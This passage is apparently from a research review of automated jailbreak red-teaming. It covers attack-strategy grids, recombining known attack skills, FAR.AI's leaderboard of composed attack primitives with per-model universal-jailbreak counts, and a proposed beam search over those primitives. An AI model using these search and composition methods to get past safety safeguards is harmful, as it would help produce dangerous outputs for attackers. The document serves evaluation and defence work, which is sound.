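Coverage can be high even when many attacks fail, because a cell counts as covered whether or not its prompt works. On Gemma, the original prompts covered about 18 cells with an average harm score of 0.12, while the new method's covered cells averaged 0.62. The QD-Score is more informative, but many mediocre attacks can produce the same score as fewer strong ones.

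The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is uneven because Rainbow Teaming started from the original prompts, while the trained attackers started from prompts that another attack method had already improved. The comparison with GFlowNets is fairer because GFlowNets had the same starting point and number of evaluations as the trained attackers. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles, their method kept its lead. But they didn't rescore the harm, so the final result comes from the same harm judge that the attackers trained against.

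Neither grid measures coverage of combinations, because both assign each prompt only one style. A prompt that combines role play with misspellings goes in one cell or the other. Giving every pair of the 11 styles its own column would add 55 columns, or 770 cells across the 14 risks. With 50 strategies there are 1,225 pairs, so a grid with a cell for every pair quickly becomes impractical. A beam search could use fewer cells by grouping combinations by core strategy and keeping the best one or two in each group.

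### Whether new attacks recombine old skills

Dabas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of skills from earlier ones. If so, combinations drawn from a large enough pool of known strategies could cover most future attacks.

One study examined 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills that each attack used and compressed them into a smaller dictionary of primitives, with descriptions written by language models. The researchers then tested whether attacks that weren't used to build the dictionary could be explained as combinations of a few of its entries.

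In general, sparse dictionary learning represents each item as a list of numbers $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few dictionary entries. If the columns of $D$ are the entries and $\alpha$ contains the amount of each one used, the method looks for the $\alpha$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - D\alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many entries or large amounts of them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

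Dabas and colleagues found that combinations of a few earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Some improvement is expected, because adding entries to a dictionary can't make the best reconstruction worse. It is more useful to know whether the remaining error becomes small, including for the attacks that matter most.

Models trained on varied combinations of the primitives resisted unseen attacks substantially better, including multi-turn attacks, while over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more training data did not. This resistance is stronger evidence than the reconstructions because it shows that the combinations have a practical use against unseen attacks.

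However, explaining an attack after it appears is easier than producing it beforehand, because the exact wording and the way the parts fit together may matter as much as the list of skills. A stricter test would build a dictionary from attacks published before some date, use it to generate attacks on a model trained to resist all the earlier attacks, and check whether this exposes the weaknesses that people discovered later.

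There is also evidence that known lists miss some attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red discovered a new class of direct prompt injection. The search by Xiong and colleagues succeeded more often after it added principles learned from its own failures to the 11 human-written ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* notes that real jailbreaks evolve and often fall outside the data used to build defences, so the defences fail.

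These findings don't necessarily contradict the claim by Dabas and colleagues that new attacks are largely, but not entirely, made of old skills. A new injection might also look like a combination of old skills when described in general terms. But a defence has to work on actual prompts, and a model can miss a new version of a familiar idea.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

The AI Security Leaderboard, which the nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, is the largest public test of composed attacks on leading models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 base strategies, which they call primitives: 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. A few were FAR.AI's own, but most came from published papers, code repositories and online communities. The researchers usually rewrote these because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

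With at most one transformation per attack, the primitives allow more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tested 1,500:

- A random pool of 1,000, spread evenly over the core strategies, with everything else drawn at random.
- An expert pool of 500, also spread evenly over the core strategies, for which one experienced red-teamer chose the other parts.

The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save queries, the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

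| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random pool | Universal jailbreaks, expert pool | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly reused a small set of primitives that also raised the success rate in the random pool, and left out some that had little effect or lowered it. The average success rates of the two pools varied across models and areas in almost the same way (rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but didn't reveal different ones. But both pools used the same set of primitives,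 so neither could have revealed a weakness that only strategies outside that set exploit.

A response counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed that it was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. When checked against human labels on 600 responses, the evaluators wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%, and an attack would need to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

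*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every area tested. The technical report doesn't support that claim, at least by its own definition of a universal jailbreak, because neither pool contained one that worked on Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What zero successes means

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because the random pool is a true random sample and none of its 1,000 attacks succeeded, universal jailbreaks probably make up less than 0.3% of the attack space. In a space of 100 million attacks, there could still be up to 300,000 of them.

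Timm and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a cost to the attacker. They estimate that if a universal jailbreak exists for one of these models, finding it would cost at least $14,200 on average. This assumes that the attacker uses their toolkit and tries attacks in random order. A lucky attacker could spend much less, and one with a better search method could spend less on average.

The Leaderboard excludes methods that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, but running them for every attack and request would cost too much. Beam search is dynamic in this sense, so the Leaderboard tests the kind of attack that beam search builds but not the search itself. The Leaderboard also leaves out tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and FAR.AI withheld some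 of its attacks from the test. The launch statement calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health."

All of these models have since been replaced. Two newer tests cover more recent models, but use different methods. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with a dangerous request. In November 2026, attempts on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, while attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 95% at the 5.7% rate and 51% at the 1.4% rate. These figures can't be compared directly with the Leaderboard's because the Leaderboard counts only attacks that work on most requests in an area.

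### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test makes models comparable because it uses the same attacks, requests and judges for each one. It can also show whether a new version has improved. For example, the universal jailbreaks in biology that the expert pool had found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other area. If each laboratory ran its own adaptive search, a low success rate could mean either a robust model or a poor search.

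The comparison applies only to the attacks tested. When Hsiung and colleagues changed the type of attack on image classifiers, the ranking of the leading networks changed considerably. A model could likewise do well on FAR.AI's primitives and badly on other primitives, especially since the best attacks found by h4rm3l often worked poorly on other models.

Once a test is public, developers can train on it or on similar attacks, which may raise their scores more than their models' real robustness. In a small experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,200 prompts from their search. The success rate of 300 similar held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the whole search again on the new model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded. The training had helped, but by much less than the held-out prompts suggested.

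Attackers outside the laboratory adapt too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests of deployed systems, Davies reports that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. This suggests that defences can make attacks take much longer without eliminating them, and that the time needed is a more useful measure than whether the testers succeeded.

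Test designers can reduce the problem by keeping attacks secret and replacing them regularly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects attacks through public competitions, and FAR.AI plans to update its standard as attacks change. Each update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the designers retest the older models.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. The Leaderboard's requests are all harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common attack techniques.

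Counting successful attacks also doesn't show how much harm each could do. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal is based on CVSS, a standard way of rating the severity of software vulnerabilities. A developer could use such grades to decide which of the many successful attacks found by a search to defend against first.

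A fixed test and an adaptive search can use the same list of strategies. With FAR.AI's primitives, a width-8 beam could test the 23 core strategies, keep the best eight and add up to three other primitives to each, one at a time. That takes at most 23 + 8 × (44 + 43 + 42) = 1,055 candidates, about as many as the random pool. Running the beam and the random pool on the same model, with the same requests and judges, would show how much the search improves on random selection. For the most resistant models, the beam would probably need graded scores.
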